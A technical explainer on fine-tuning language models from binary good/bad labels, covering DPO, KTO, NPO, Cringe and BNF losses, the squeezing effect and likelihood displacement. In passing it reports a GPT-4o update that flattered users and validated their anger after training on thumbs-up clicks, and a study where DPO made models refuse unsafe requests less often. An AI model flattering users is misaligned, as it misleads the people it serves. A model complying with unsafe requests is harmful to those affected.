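# Fine-tuning language models from win/lose labels when only some outputs are labelled

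## Binary labels, preference pairs and missing labels

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it so that its answers are more often correct, safe or useful. Fine-tuning requires evidence of which answers are good. One kind that is easy to collect is a good or bad mark on a single answer, based on, for example, whether the model's code passed its tests or whether the user liked the reply. Training on these marks raises the probability of answers marked good and lowers the probability of answers marked bad. Often, many of the model's other answers have no mark.

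### A model as a distribution over outputs

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to every possible output $y$. The model gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole output. A product of hundreds of probabilities is unmanageably small, so practitioners take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. This logarithm is called the output's log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and is closer to zero for more probable outputs.

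The probabilities of all possible outputs for a prompt add up to one. Training can therefore make an output more likely only by making others less likely, and when it lowers the probability of a bad answer, that probability moves to other outputs.

A small invented example makes this easy to follow. One prompt has just four possible outputs, and somebody has judged two of them.

| Output | Probability | Log-likelihood | Label |
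|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.92 | losing |
| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | winning |
| C | 0.2 | −1.61 | none |
| D | 0.1 | −2.30 | none |

The model's most probable output is a bad one, and C and D are unlabelled, so we don't know whether they are good. Real models have far more than four possible outputs, so the unlabelled share of the probability is usually much larger than the 0.3 in this example.

### Fine-tuning, the reference model and the KL penalty

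The simplest form of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-likelihood of each token in a collection of good answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two further stages. Preference fine-tuning uses judgements of whole responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses automatic checks of correctness. Lambert points out that preference training also shows a model which responses to avoid, whereas supervised fine-tuning only supplies text to imitate.

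Most of these methods keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before the training began. This reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the yardstick for change. If training moves B from 0.3 to 0.6, the ratio of new to old probability is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. Averaging that log ratio over the outputs of the trained model $\pi_\theta$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual basis of a KL penalty:

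$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. If the probability of A falls from 0.4 to 0.1, that of B rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and those of C and D stay the same, the divergence is 0.28. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the standard objective, which is to maximise the average reward (a numerical score for each output) minus $\beta$ times this divergence. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference. The penalty is included because a learned reward is accurate only on outputs like those it was fitted to, and because without the penalty the model may end up producing a single high-scoring answer.

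The direction of the divergence can strongly affect how much it resists a method that lowers the probability of losing outputs. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) reverses the usual direction by averaging over the reference model's outputs. For the change just described, the two versions hardly differ (0.35 against 0.28). But if A's probability falls to zero and B's is 0.7, the usual version is only 0.59, while the reversed one is infinite.

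### Labels on one output, labels on two

A binary label marks a single output as winning or losing, without relating it to any other output. In the notation of Abdolmaleki and colleagues, a dataset with binary labels contains prompts, outputs and, for each output, a number $s$ that is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label showing which one was judged better. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) divides such data into four components: a distribution of prompts, a source for each of the two outputs (often the same model for both), and the probability that the judge prefers one output to the other. Whoever collects the data chooses the first three, while the probability depends on the judges.

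To get from comparisons to scores, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every output has a hidden reward $r$ and the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under Bradley–Terry, two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. The model's assumption is strong, because it fixes how preferences combine and real judges' preferences need not follow that rule. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, if judges prefer one answer to a second with probability 0.6, and the second to a third with probability 0.7, Bradley–Terry requires that they prefer the first to the third with probability of about 0.778.

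Adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a prompt also leaves the predictions unchanged. Rewards of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as rewards of −4 and −5, so a preference pair doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were bad.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the KL-penalised objective and solve it for the reward. At the optimum, the reward of an output equals $\beta$ times its log ratio to the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is hopeless to compute, but it is the same for both outputs of a pair and cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. Write $y_w$ for the preferred output, $y_l$ for the other, and $\rho(y)$ for an output's log ratio, the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. What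 remains is the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. At the start of training both log ratios are zero and every pair contributes $\log 2$, or 0.69. Each update then raises the preferred output and lowers the other, with more force on pairs that the model's own log ratios put in the wrong order.

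Suppose B is the preferred output, A is the other, and $\beta = 0.1$. Moving A to 0.1 and B to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.59. Moving A to 0.04 and B to 0.15 also lowers it, to 0.62, even though B has lost half its probability and C and D now hold 0.81 between them. This happens because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of B and A. A fall in the probability of preferred outputs during training meant to favour them is called likelihood displacement.

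### Turning a pair into two binary labels

Most public datasets of human judgements consist of pairs, so researchers who study binary labels often create them from those pairs. In *KTO*, which introduced a loss that scores each output against a reference point, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled the preferred output in each pair as winning and the other as losing, which turned $n$ pairs into $2n$ labelled examples. They rightly call this "a naive assumption", since it supposes that every pair contains one good output and one bad one.

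If a judge would score two answers 9 and 8 out of ten, converting the pair into one win and one loss makes training push down a good answer. If the scores would be 3 and 2, training promotes a poor one. If the judge ranks three answers and the dataset contains all three pairs, the middle answer is labelled a win once and a loss once. Where ratings exist, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labelling answers above a threshold as wins and those below it as losses. This gives two good answers the same label, but somebody must choose the threshold.

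In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting preference pairs into separate labels hurts training. They fine-tuned Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, on about 10,000 instructions with human preferences, once with each pair split into two labels and once with the pairs intact. Both versions used the same loss, but the intact version reduced its effect on a pair once the preferred output was already much more probable than the other. After one round of training, the intact version won 52.0% of comparisons against answers from an older OpenAI model, and the split version won 45.9%. With that loss, keeping the pairs intact therefore raised the win rate by about six points. Ethayarajh and colleagues found no such disadvantage with their own loss, KTO, which on split pairs matched or beat DPO on intact ones in models of 1 to 30 billion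 parameters. The penalty for splitting seems to depend more on the particular loss than on the labels.

Converting binary labels into preference pairs is safer than the reverse but yields less data. A winning and a losing output to the same prompt make a sound pair, as B and A do in the example. Two winning outputs don't make a pair, and C and D can't be paired with anything because they are unlabelled. The two labels therefore supply one of the six possible comparisons among the four outputs.

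### What can be missing

Chat products commonly put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each reply. If a user reads the reply and clicks neither, the output is unlabelled, like C and D. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added a reward signal based on these clicks to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. A developer can drop the replies without a click or guess their labels. A label guessed by a model is called a pseudo-label. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) describes a method that learns a reward threshold from a small set of pairs and uses it to label a much larger set of unjudged outputs. Guessing is riskier if people click mainly when something annoys them, because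 the judged replies then represent the rest poorly.

An output can also have a label without having a counterpart. Suppose a coding model writes one program per task, and each program is labelled pass or fail using unit tests, which are small checks with known correct results. Every output then has a label, but no task has two outputs to compare. Sampling more programs provides a preference pair only when some pass and others fail, and on a hard task all of them may fail. DPO cannot use unpaired outputs because its formula needs both a $y_w$ and a $y_l$, but a loss built on binary labels can. Ethayarajh and colleagues imitated this situation in some of their experiments by keeping only one output per prompt and discarding its partner.

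Some datasets contain only one kind of label. People use an abuse-report button to report offensive replies, for example, but not to confirm that a reply was harmless. In the example, A would be labelled as losing, and B would be unlabelled like C and D, even though it is good. Abdolmaleki and colleagues designed their method to handle this case too, and found that the KL penalty becomes necessary when only losing outputs are available. Without it, the training objective only makes A less likely and does not specify what to preserve.

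The term "one-sided feedback" covers cases where only one kind of label can be trusted, even if users have both a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. This differs from having only one kind of label. OpenAI regards a thumbs-down as a usually reliable sign that something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which makes a thumbs-up weaker evidence.

### Fixed datasets and fresh samples

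In fixed-dataset training, developers collect all the outputs and labels before training starts. The original form of DPO works this way. On-policy training repeatedly samples outputs from the current model, labels them and updates the model on them ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model).

The code editor Cursor trains its Tab model on whether users accept its suggestions. The model proposes the next edit, and the user presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day. The formula used to update the model holds only for suggestions sampled from the current version, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

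Training on fresh samples automatically puts less pressure on a losing output as that output becomes rarer. In the running example, A appears about 40 times in 100 fresh samples at the start and about 10 times once its probability has dropped to 0.1. With a fixed dataset, training uses the record of A on every pass, however rare A has become.

A loss for binary labels normally has a positive term, which raises the probability of winning outputs, and a negative term, which lowers the probability of losing ones. The negative weight ratio is the weight on one losing output divided by the weight on one winning output. Cursor's post gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, which makes the ratio one third. If users accept a quarter of the suggestions, there are three rejections for each acceptance, so rejections carry as much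 total weight as acceptances despite the lower weight on each. At that acceptance rate the expected reward of a suggestion is zero, so showing a suggestion raises the expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

On-policy training uses labels quickly and users provide them slowly, so much of this training relies on a verifier, a program or model that labels outputs automatically. For code, the verifier is typically a set of unit tests, which run the generated program on predefined cases, as *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) describes. A verifier can label every sampled output, but some labels may be wrong. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that execution-based checks depend heavily on the quality of the tests. A faulty program can pass if the tests cover too few cases.

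Verifiers also make possible the measure in which many of the results come, pass@k: the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one problem, draw $n$ answers (at least $k$), count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of $k$ contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The score is the average over problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends this formula over the shortcut of putting the observed success rate $\hat p$ into $1-(1-\hat p)^k$, which comes out too low on average. For 50 correct answers in 200, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts pass@10 at about 0.94, which is the shortcut's value; the formula above gives 0.95.

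Pass@1 and pass@k for larger $k$ can rank two models in opposite orders. For example, model A might solve each of two problems 30% of the time, while model B always solves the first and never the second. Model B has the higher pass@1, at 0.5 compared with 0.3. On pass@10, model B still scores 0.5, but model A scores 0.97.

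## Penalising a losing output, and where its probability goes

Supervised fine-tuning handles winning outputs by raising their log-likelihood. Losing outputs need a negative term, and researchers have proposed several. These terms differ mainly in whether their downward push on a losing output's probability fades once that output is rare. None of them fully controls where the freed probability goes, and winning outputs can lose probability too.

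### One softmax, one penalty

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat A, B, C and D from the running example (with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1) as four single tokens, and assume for now that training can change each logit without changing the others.

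The bluntest negative term is log p(A) itself, which training then makes as small as possible. Researchers who work on unlearning, the removal of memorised text from a model, call this gradient ascent, because it climbs the ordinary supervised loss. The slope of log p(A) is 1 − p(A) with respect to A's own logit, and −p(j) with respect to the logit of any other output j. One update therefore moves the four logits by

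$$-0.6,\quad +0.3,\quad +0.2,\quad +0.1$$

times the step size. The label concerns A alone, yet B's logit rises three times as much as D's, purely because B was three times as probable to begin with. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are 0.22, 0.41, 0.25 and 0.11. B happens to be the winning output, so in this case the redistribution helps.

Penalising A becomes a problem once A is rare. The push on A's logit is 1 − p(A), so it grows from 0.6 when p(A) is 0.4 to 0.9 when p(A) is 0.1 and 0.996 when p(A) is 0.004. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, compare this with the same loss applied to a winning output, where the slope shrinks as the output becomes more probable and training settles down. With the sign reversed, each fall in probability speeds up the next. The loss also has no floor, because log p(A) can fall without limit.

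### Negative terms that fade

Unlikelihood training replaces log p(A) with −log(1 − p(A)). In their paper on the Cringe loss, Xu and colleagues credit the method to a 2020 paper by Welleck and colleagues. Its push on A's logit equals p(A), so the first update moves the four logits by −0.4, +0.2, +0.13 and +0.07, and the push shrinks toward zero as p(A) does. The term therefore has little effect on the logit of a bad token that was improbable from the start. A token with probability 0.01 receives a push of 0.01, compared with 0.99 from the plain penalty.

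Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, measures the fall against the reference model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, obtained it by taking the DPO loss and deleting the preferred output. With $\rho(y)$ again for an output's log ratio to the reference model, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\beta\rho(y)}\big)\Big]$$

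The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of $\log p$ multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta\rho(y))$. At the start of training, the log ratio $\rho(y)$ is zero and the factor is 1, so the first NPO update is identical to plain gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 0.02 once $p(A)$ has fallen a hundredfold.

The factor depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the earlier DPO example, the same hundredfold fall only reduces the factor to 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. Length matters too, because the log ratio is summed over an output's tokens. In a 200-token answer, each token needs to lose only about 2% of its probability to produce a hundredfold fall, so a $\beta$ of 1 would switch the penalty off almost at once.

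The Cringe loss, which Adolphs and colleagues introduced in 2022, works token by token and names a replacement. For each token in a losing output, the method takes the model's $k$ highest-scoring alternatives, leaves out the penalised token and samples one of the rest according to its probability. If $s^-$ is the logit of the bad token and $s^*$ that of the sampled alternative, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+e^{s^-}}$$

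If B is sampled as the alternative to A, one update lowers A's logit by 0.57, raises B's by the same amount, and leaves those of C and D unchanged. The updates get smaller as A's logit falls relative to B's.

According to Xu and colleagues, the reason for naming a replacement is that a penalty alone may accidentally raise the probability of rare or poor tokens. In the four-output example, D does gain probability from the first plain update, though it gains the least. Cringe excludes the rare tokens, but it samples the alternative without evidence that it is any good. With $k = 2$, it would pick B 60% of the time and C, which nobody has judged, 40%. It also penalises every token of the losing output, including the harmless ones.

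Mao and colleagues designed the bidirectional negative feedback loss, BNF, so that the push is greatest where the model still agrees with its reference and fades in both directions from there. For a token with probability $p$ in the trained model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ in the reference model, the size of the push on its logit is

$$\begin{cases} p\,\dfrac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}} & \text{if } p < p_{\text{ref}} \\[2ex] 1-p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

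divided by the length of the output, with the sign depending on the label. For A this is 0.6 at the start and 1.5 times p(A) after that. BNF has no $\beta$ to tune.

The table shows how much each term changes A's logit in one update with a step size of 1, at three stages as A's probability falls. The probabilities of B, C and D stay in the same proportion to one another, which affects only the Cringe row.

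| Negative term | p(A) = 0.4 | p(A) = 0.1 | p(A) = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p | −0.60 | −0.90 | −0.996 |
| Unlikelihood | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.004 |
| NPO, β = 1 | −0.60 | −0.36 | −0.020 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.84 | −0.77 |
| Cringe, A against B | −0.57 | −0.18 | −0.008 |
| BNF | −0.60 | −0.15 | −0.006 |

### How these terms perform

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented author biographies with 20 questions on each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They counted forgetting as successful if the model's behaviour on questions about those authors did not differ significantly (p > 0.05) from that of a model trained without them.

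Plain gradient ascent soon reduced the model's performance on everything else to zero and turned its answers into gibberish. On the 1% task, forgetting was best at the sixth update and then worsened sharply. On the larger tasks, gradient ascent never passed the test. Stopping early can limit the damage, but the best time to stop varied between tasks with no visible pattern.

Only the NPO methods passed the 5% task. On the 10% task, the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's ability was NPO combined with ordinary training on the authors to be retained. Zhang and colleagues also analysed a much simpler model, a logistic regression on nearly unrelated examples. They proved that its distance from the initial model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent but with the logarithm of that number under NPO, so the model keeps drifting under NPO, but much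 more slowly.

NPO's results depended heavily on the retained data. As the weight on that data rose from 0 to 2, the model kept more of its ability, as expected, and also forgot better. Zhang and colleagues think the likely reason is that training on retained answers preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) arrive at the same expression as NPO by dropping the preferred output from DPO. They warn that this penalty leads to "catastrophic unlearning" unless something else constrains the model.

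Unlearning is also an easier test in one respect. Any plausible wrong answer can replace a forgotten biography, but a developer who penalises a failed program wants the model to write a working one instead.

Xu and colleagues tested the Cringe loss in a setting closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They used it to train GPT-2 Medium, a small 2019 model, not to repeat itself, labelling outputs with a repeated three-token sequence as losing and the rest as winning. One round of training cut the average number of repeats per output from 15.2 to 1.2, close to the 0.9 in human text. Overlap with the human continuations, a rough measure of quality, fell slightly, from 0.1165 to 0.1125. The gains were broader on general instructions, where Llama-7B's win rate rose from 36.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 47.7% after two rounds with binary labels. Xu and colleagues used no KL penalty and saw no sign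 that they needed one.

For BNF, Mao and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. They measured chat quality on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user queries on which a judge model compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4, and arithmetic on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
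|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 78.5 |
| DPO | 62.2 | 70.5 |
| KTO | 45.8 | 78.8 |
| BNF | 52.1 | 77.0 |
| BNF, no complete pairs | 48.4 | 80.1 |

BNF improved chat a good deal less than DPO did, but it preserved nearly all of the model's arithmetic ability. This trade-off varied between models. On Gemma-2-9B, BNF and DPO scored almost the same on both tests. On Mistral-7B, BNF did better than DPO in chat (34.5% against 30.4%) but worse in arithmetic (39.7% against 42.2%).

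The last row is closest to real binary labels. Mao and colleagues randomly hid one output from every pair, and the model still improved by 12 points in chat. It did less well than with complete pairs, but hiding outputs also halves the data, so the missing comparisons may not be the cause. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that random hiding only simulates unpaired feedback, and that they don't know whether the method works on models with 30 billion parameters or more.

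### Squeezing

In the example so far, B was both the winning output and the most probable alternative to A. Suppose instead that the losing label had gone to D, the least probable output. The plain penalty then moves the logits of A, B, C and D by +0.4, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.9. Repeating the update with a step size of 1 gives these probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
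| Penalty on A, five updates | 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Penalty on D, one update | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Penalty on D, five updates | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |

Each update raises the other outputs' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable output's lead compounds. When D is penalised, nearly all the gain goes to A, and the winning output B loses almost half its probability even though no update targeted it.

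Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They analysed how a single fine-tuning step on one example changes the probabilities of other outputs, to explain why running DPO for too long on a fixed dataset makes even the preferred outputs less likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) summarises the result as the squeezed probability moving to whichever output the model was most confident in before the update. That paper observed the same behaviour when tracking 500 training examples about code quality and variants of their answers.

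The danger comes from penalising losing outputs that are already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces squeezing to these "easy negatives" and finds that DPO's built-in weight does too little to limit their effect. One reason is that the weight depends on how far an output's probability has moved relative to the reference model, so at the start of training it is the same for a losing output with probability 0.1 as for one with probability 0.0001. NPO and BNF also start at full strength whatever the output's probability. Unlikelihood pushes less on unlikely outputs, so its first push on D would be 0.1 instead of 0.9.

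Fixed datasets contain many easy negatives, because another model or a person often wrote the outputs. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from the logarithm in the loss. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so the term for the rejected output can dominate the term for the preferred output. If the probabilities of both then fall, the lost probability must go to outputs that are not in the dataset.

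### When outputs share parameters

A real network cannot change one logit without changing others. It computes each logit as the inner product of a hidden embedding vector, which represents the prompt and the tokens so far, and an unembedding vector, which represents the candidate token. Similar outputs tend to have similar vectors, so an update that penalises one also lowers the logits of the others.

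This can hurt B if A and B share a parameter. Suppose, in the same example, that a shared parameter enters both logits with a weight of 2. One plain update penalising A lowers this parameter, which takes a further 1.2 off each of the two logits. B's logit now falls by 0.9 instead of rising by 0.3. The probabilities become 0.12 for A, 0.22 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.20 for D. B, the winning output, has lost a quarter of its probability, and C, which nobody judged, is now the most likely output.

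This is likelihood displacement but not squeezing, because C was never the most probable output. It is more useful to distinguish the two terms, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as names for one phenomenon. Squeezing needs no similarity between outputs and moves probability to the most probable one, while displacement only means that winning outputs became less likely, for whatever reason. The fading terms help less here than against collapse. They limit how long the push lasts, but NPO's first update, for instance, is the same as the plain one, so B would fall just as far.

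An equally weighted positive term on B would cancel the push on the shared parameter. An unpaired losing output lacks the positive term that a preference pair always supplies. Mao and colleagues give the example of two solutions to a sum that begin identically and then continue "3 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 5 = 7". In a pair, the shared opening cancels out of the DPO loss. If the dataset contains only the wrong solution, the negative term lowers the probability of the correct opening as well as the mistake.

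Training on pairs is still not safe, because the contrast between two similar outputs is small and may push the model in an unhelpful direction. Mao and colleagues argue that DPO also fails to ease off in such cases as the model learns to prefer the winning output. Suppose the two solutions began equally likely, and the model now gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's weight on the pair has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.43, so it keeps pushing almost as hard as before.

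### Experiments on likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reduced the problem to one prompt and two single-token answers. The prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. The probabilities below are averages, taken when the preferred token's probability had fallen furthest.

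| Model | Preferred token, rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |

The largest fall in a winning output's probability in the table did no harm, because the probability went to another spelling of the same word. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign and reserve "catastrophic" for those in which the probability goes to something much worse. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it answer "Yes". A fall in a winning output's probability is therefore a poor measure of damage unless one also checks which outputs gained probability.

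Their explanation comes from the geometry of the vectors. Write $W_+$ and $W_-$ for the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, so whatever the two tokens have in common cancels. The log-probability of the preferred token changes for the worse as this quantity grows:

$$\langle W_+, W_-\rangle + \sum_{z \neq +,-} \pi_\theta(z|x)\,\langle W_z, W_+ - W_-\rangle$$

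The first term is large when the two tokens are similar. The sum is large when other probable tokens lie in the direction of the difference between the two, and those tokens gain probability. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared meaning, and the difference can easily point towards "Yes".

The single-prompt design also narrows down the causes. *From r to Q* (2024) had linked the fall in the probability of preferred outputs to the usual practice of fine-tuning on them before DPO. Their rewards relative to the reference model declined during DPO after that step, but stayed above zero without it. Others had blamed limited model capacity or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues still found displacement with one example, one-token outputs and no prior fine-tuning, so these factors may worsen displacement but aren't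 necessary for it.

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). It adds up the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each output, giving the vectors $H_+$ and $H_-$, and computes

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_+, H_-\rangle - \lVert H_+\rVert^2$$

A higher score means a more similar pair and predicts a larger fall in the preferred output's probability. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in two public datasets by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the size of the fall. In the groups with the lowest scores, preferred outputs became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the warning sign, did not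 predict the falls. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected output was often the longer one.

Their most consequential experiment concerned safety. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, they sampled two answers from the model, and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to compliant answers and used a reward model to break ties. DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less often, although it was meant to do the opposite. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The data didn't reward helpfulness, so the usual tension between safety and helpfulness can't explain these drops.

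Ties between refusals caused this. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of the other. Binary labels given to each answer separately would have marked both refusals as wins, so neither would have been penalised. Converting the same pairs into one win and one loss each would bring the false penalty back. Razin and colleagues did not test KTO or other losses for binary labels, so it remained unclear how badly displacement affects them.

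### The same effect on fresh samples

On-policy training should suffer less from easy negatives, because rare outputs are rarely sampled. Under the plain penalty, the average push on A is p(A) times 1 − p(A), which falls from 0.24 at the start to 0.004 once p(A) has fallen to 0.004, much as it does under unlikelihood. Ren and Sutherland also think their analysis partly explains the advantage of on-policy DPO.

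Displacement still occurs in on-policy training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common on-policy method, samples several outputs per prompt and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It penalises outputs whose reward is below the average. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) coined the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases in which a correct output becomes less likely, or barely more likely, over a training run that improved the objective, and reports that such cases are frequent. This frequency isn't comparable with the one Razin and colleagues report, because their stricter definition doesn't count correct outputs that become slightly more likely.

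*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studies models that issue search queries and read the results before answering. It derives two conditions under which wrong outputs hold back correct ones. The first is that the wrong output has low probability, which gives it a larger weight in the gradient, and the second is that its embeddings resemble those of a correct output. The second seems hard to avoid in search tasks, since a failed attempt may contain the same sensible queries as a successful one and differ only at the end. The first corresponds to the factor 1 − p in the four-output example. Fresh sampling makes low-probability outputs rare, but when one does appear in a small group, its push is still nearly full strength.

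If every sample for a prompt fails, a penalty can only push the model away from those failures, possibly into new ones. For this reason, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) skip such groups of samples in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, although they do get improvements from failures alone.

### Remedies and their costs

Filtering the data deals with similar pairs directly. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the models then refused more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Computing the scores takes only one pass of the model over the dataset, but discarding at least 85% of the labels is wasteful, particularly if people supplied them. The score also needs a winning and a losing output to the same prompt, so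 it can't screen unpaired labels without some change.

A supervised term on the winning output counteracts the negative term by raising that output's probability. In the refusal experiment it prevented the collapse, though the refusal rate rose less than with filtering. It can also weaken the rest of the training. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, CPO, which adds such a term to a DPO-style loss, kept Llama-3-8B-Instruct's arithmetic at 79.2%, but its chat win rate was 44.9%, against 62.2% for DPO. The protection is also unreliable. SLiC-HF, another loss with a supervised term, reached 46.3% in chat, but its arithmetic still dropped to 66.6%, lower than DPO's. The term's weight must also be tuned, and the term can't be used when only losing outputs are labelled.

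Duan and colleagues avoid that last problem with a loss that contrasts each human-labelled losing output with several outputs sampled from the model at different stages of training. Averaging over several samples reduces the effect of a bad one. The extra sampling takes more compute, and because the sampled outputs are unlabelled, the method is limited by the quality of the model's typical output. A KL penalty also helps preserve what the model could already do, but it holds back wanted changes along with unwanted ones.

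Another approach limits how far the losing output's probability can fall. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, reason that a rejected answer usually contains correct grammar and some sound reasoning worth keeping. Their loss therefore adds a penalty for each token of the rejected output, which grows as the token becomes less probable. With their settings and before weighting, the penalty is about 0.4 for a token with probability 0.29 and about 21 for one with probability 0.01. They also add a supervised term and a margin between the two outputs, and report better results than DPO on chat benchmarks with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The full loss has eight settings, compared with one for DPO and none for BNF. Because the penalty keeps bad tokens from becoming very improbable, the model will still sometimes produce them, which may be acceptable for a clumsy phrase but not for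 a dangerous instruction.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) likewise reduces the penalty on the rejected output, using prior knowledge to decide by how much, and reports much less squeezing. A thumbs-down alone doesn't provide that knowledge, so it has to come from another source.

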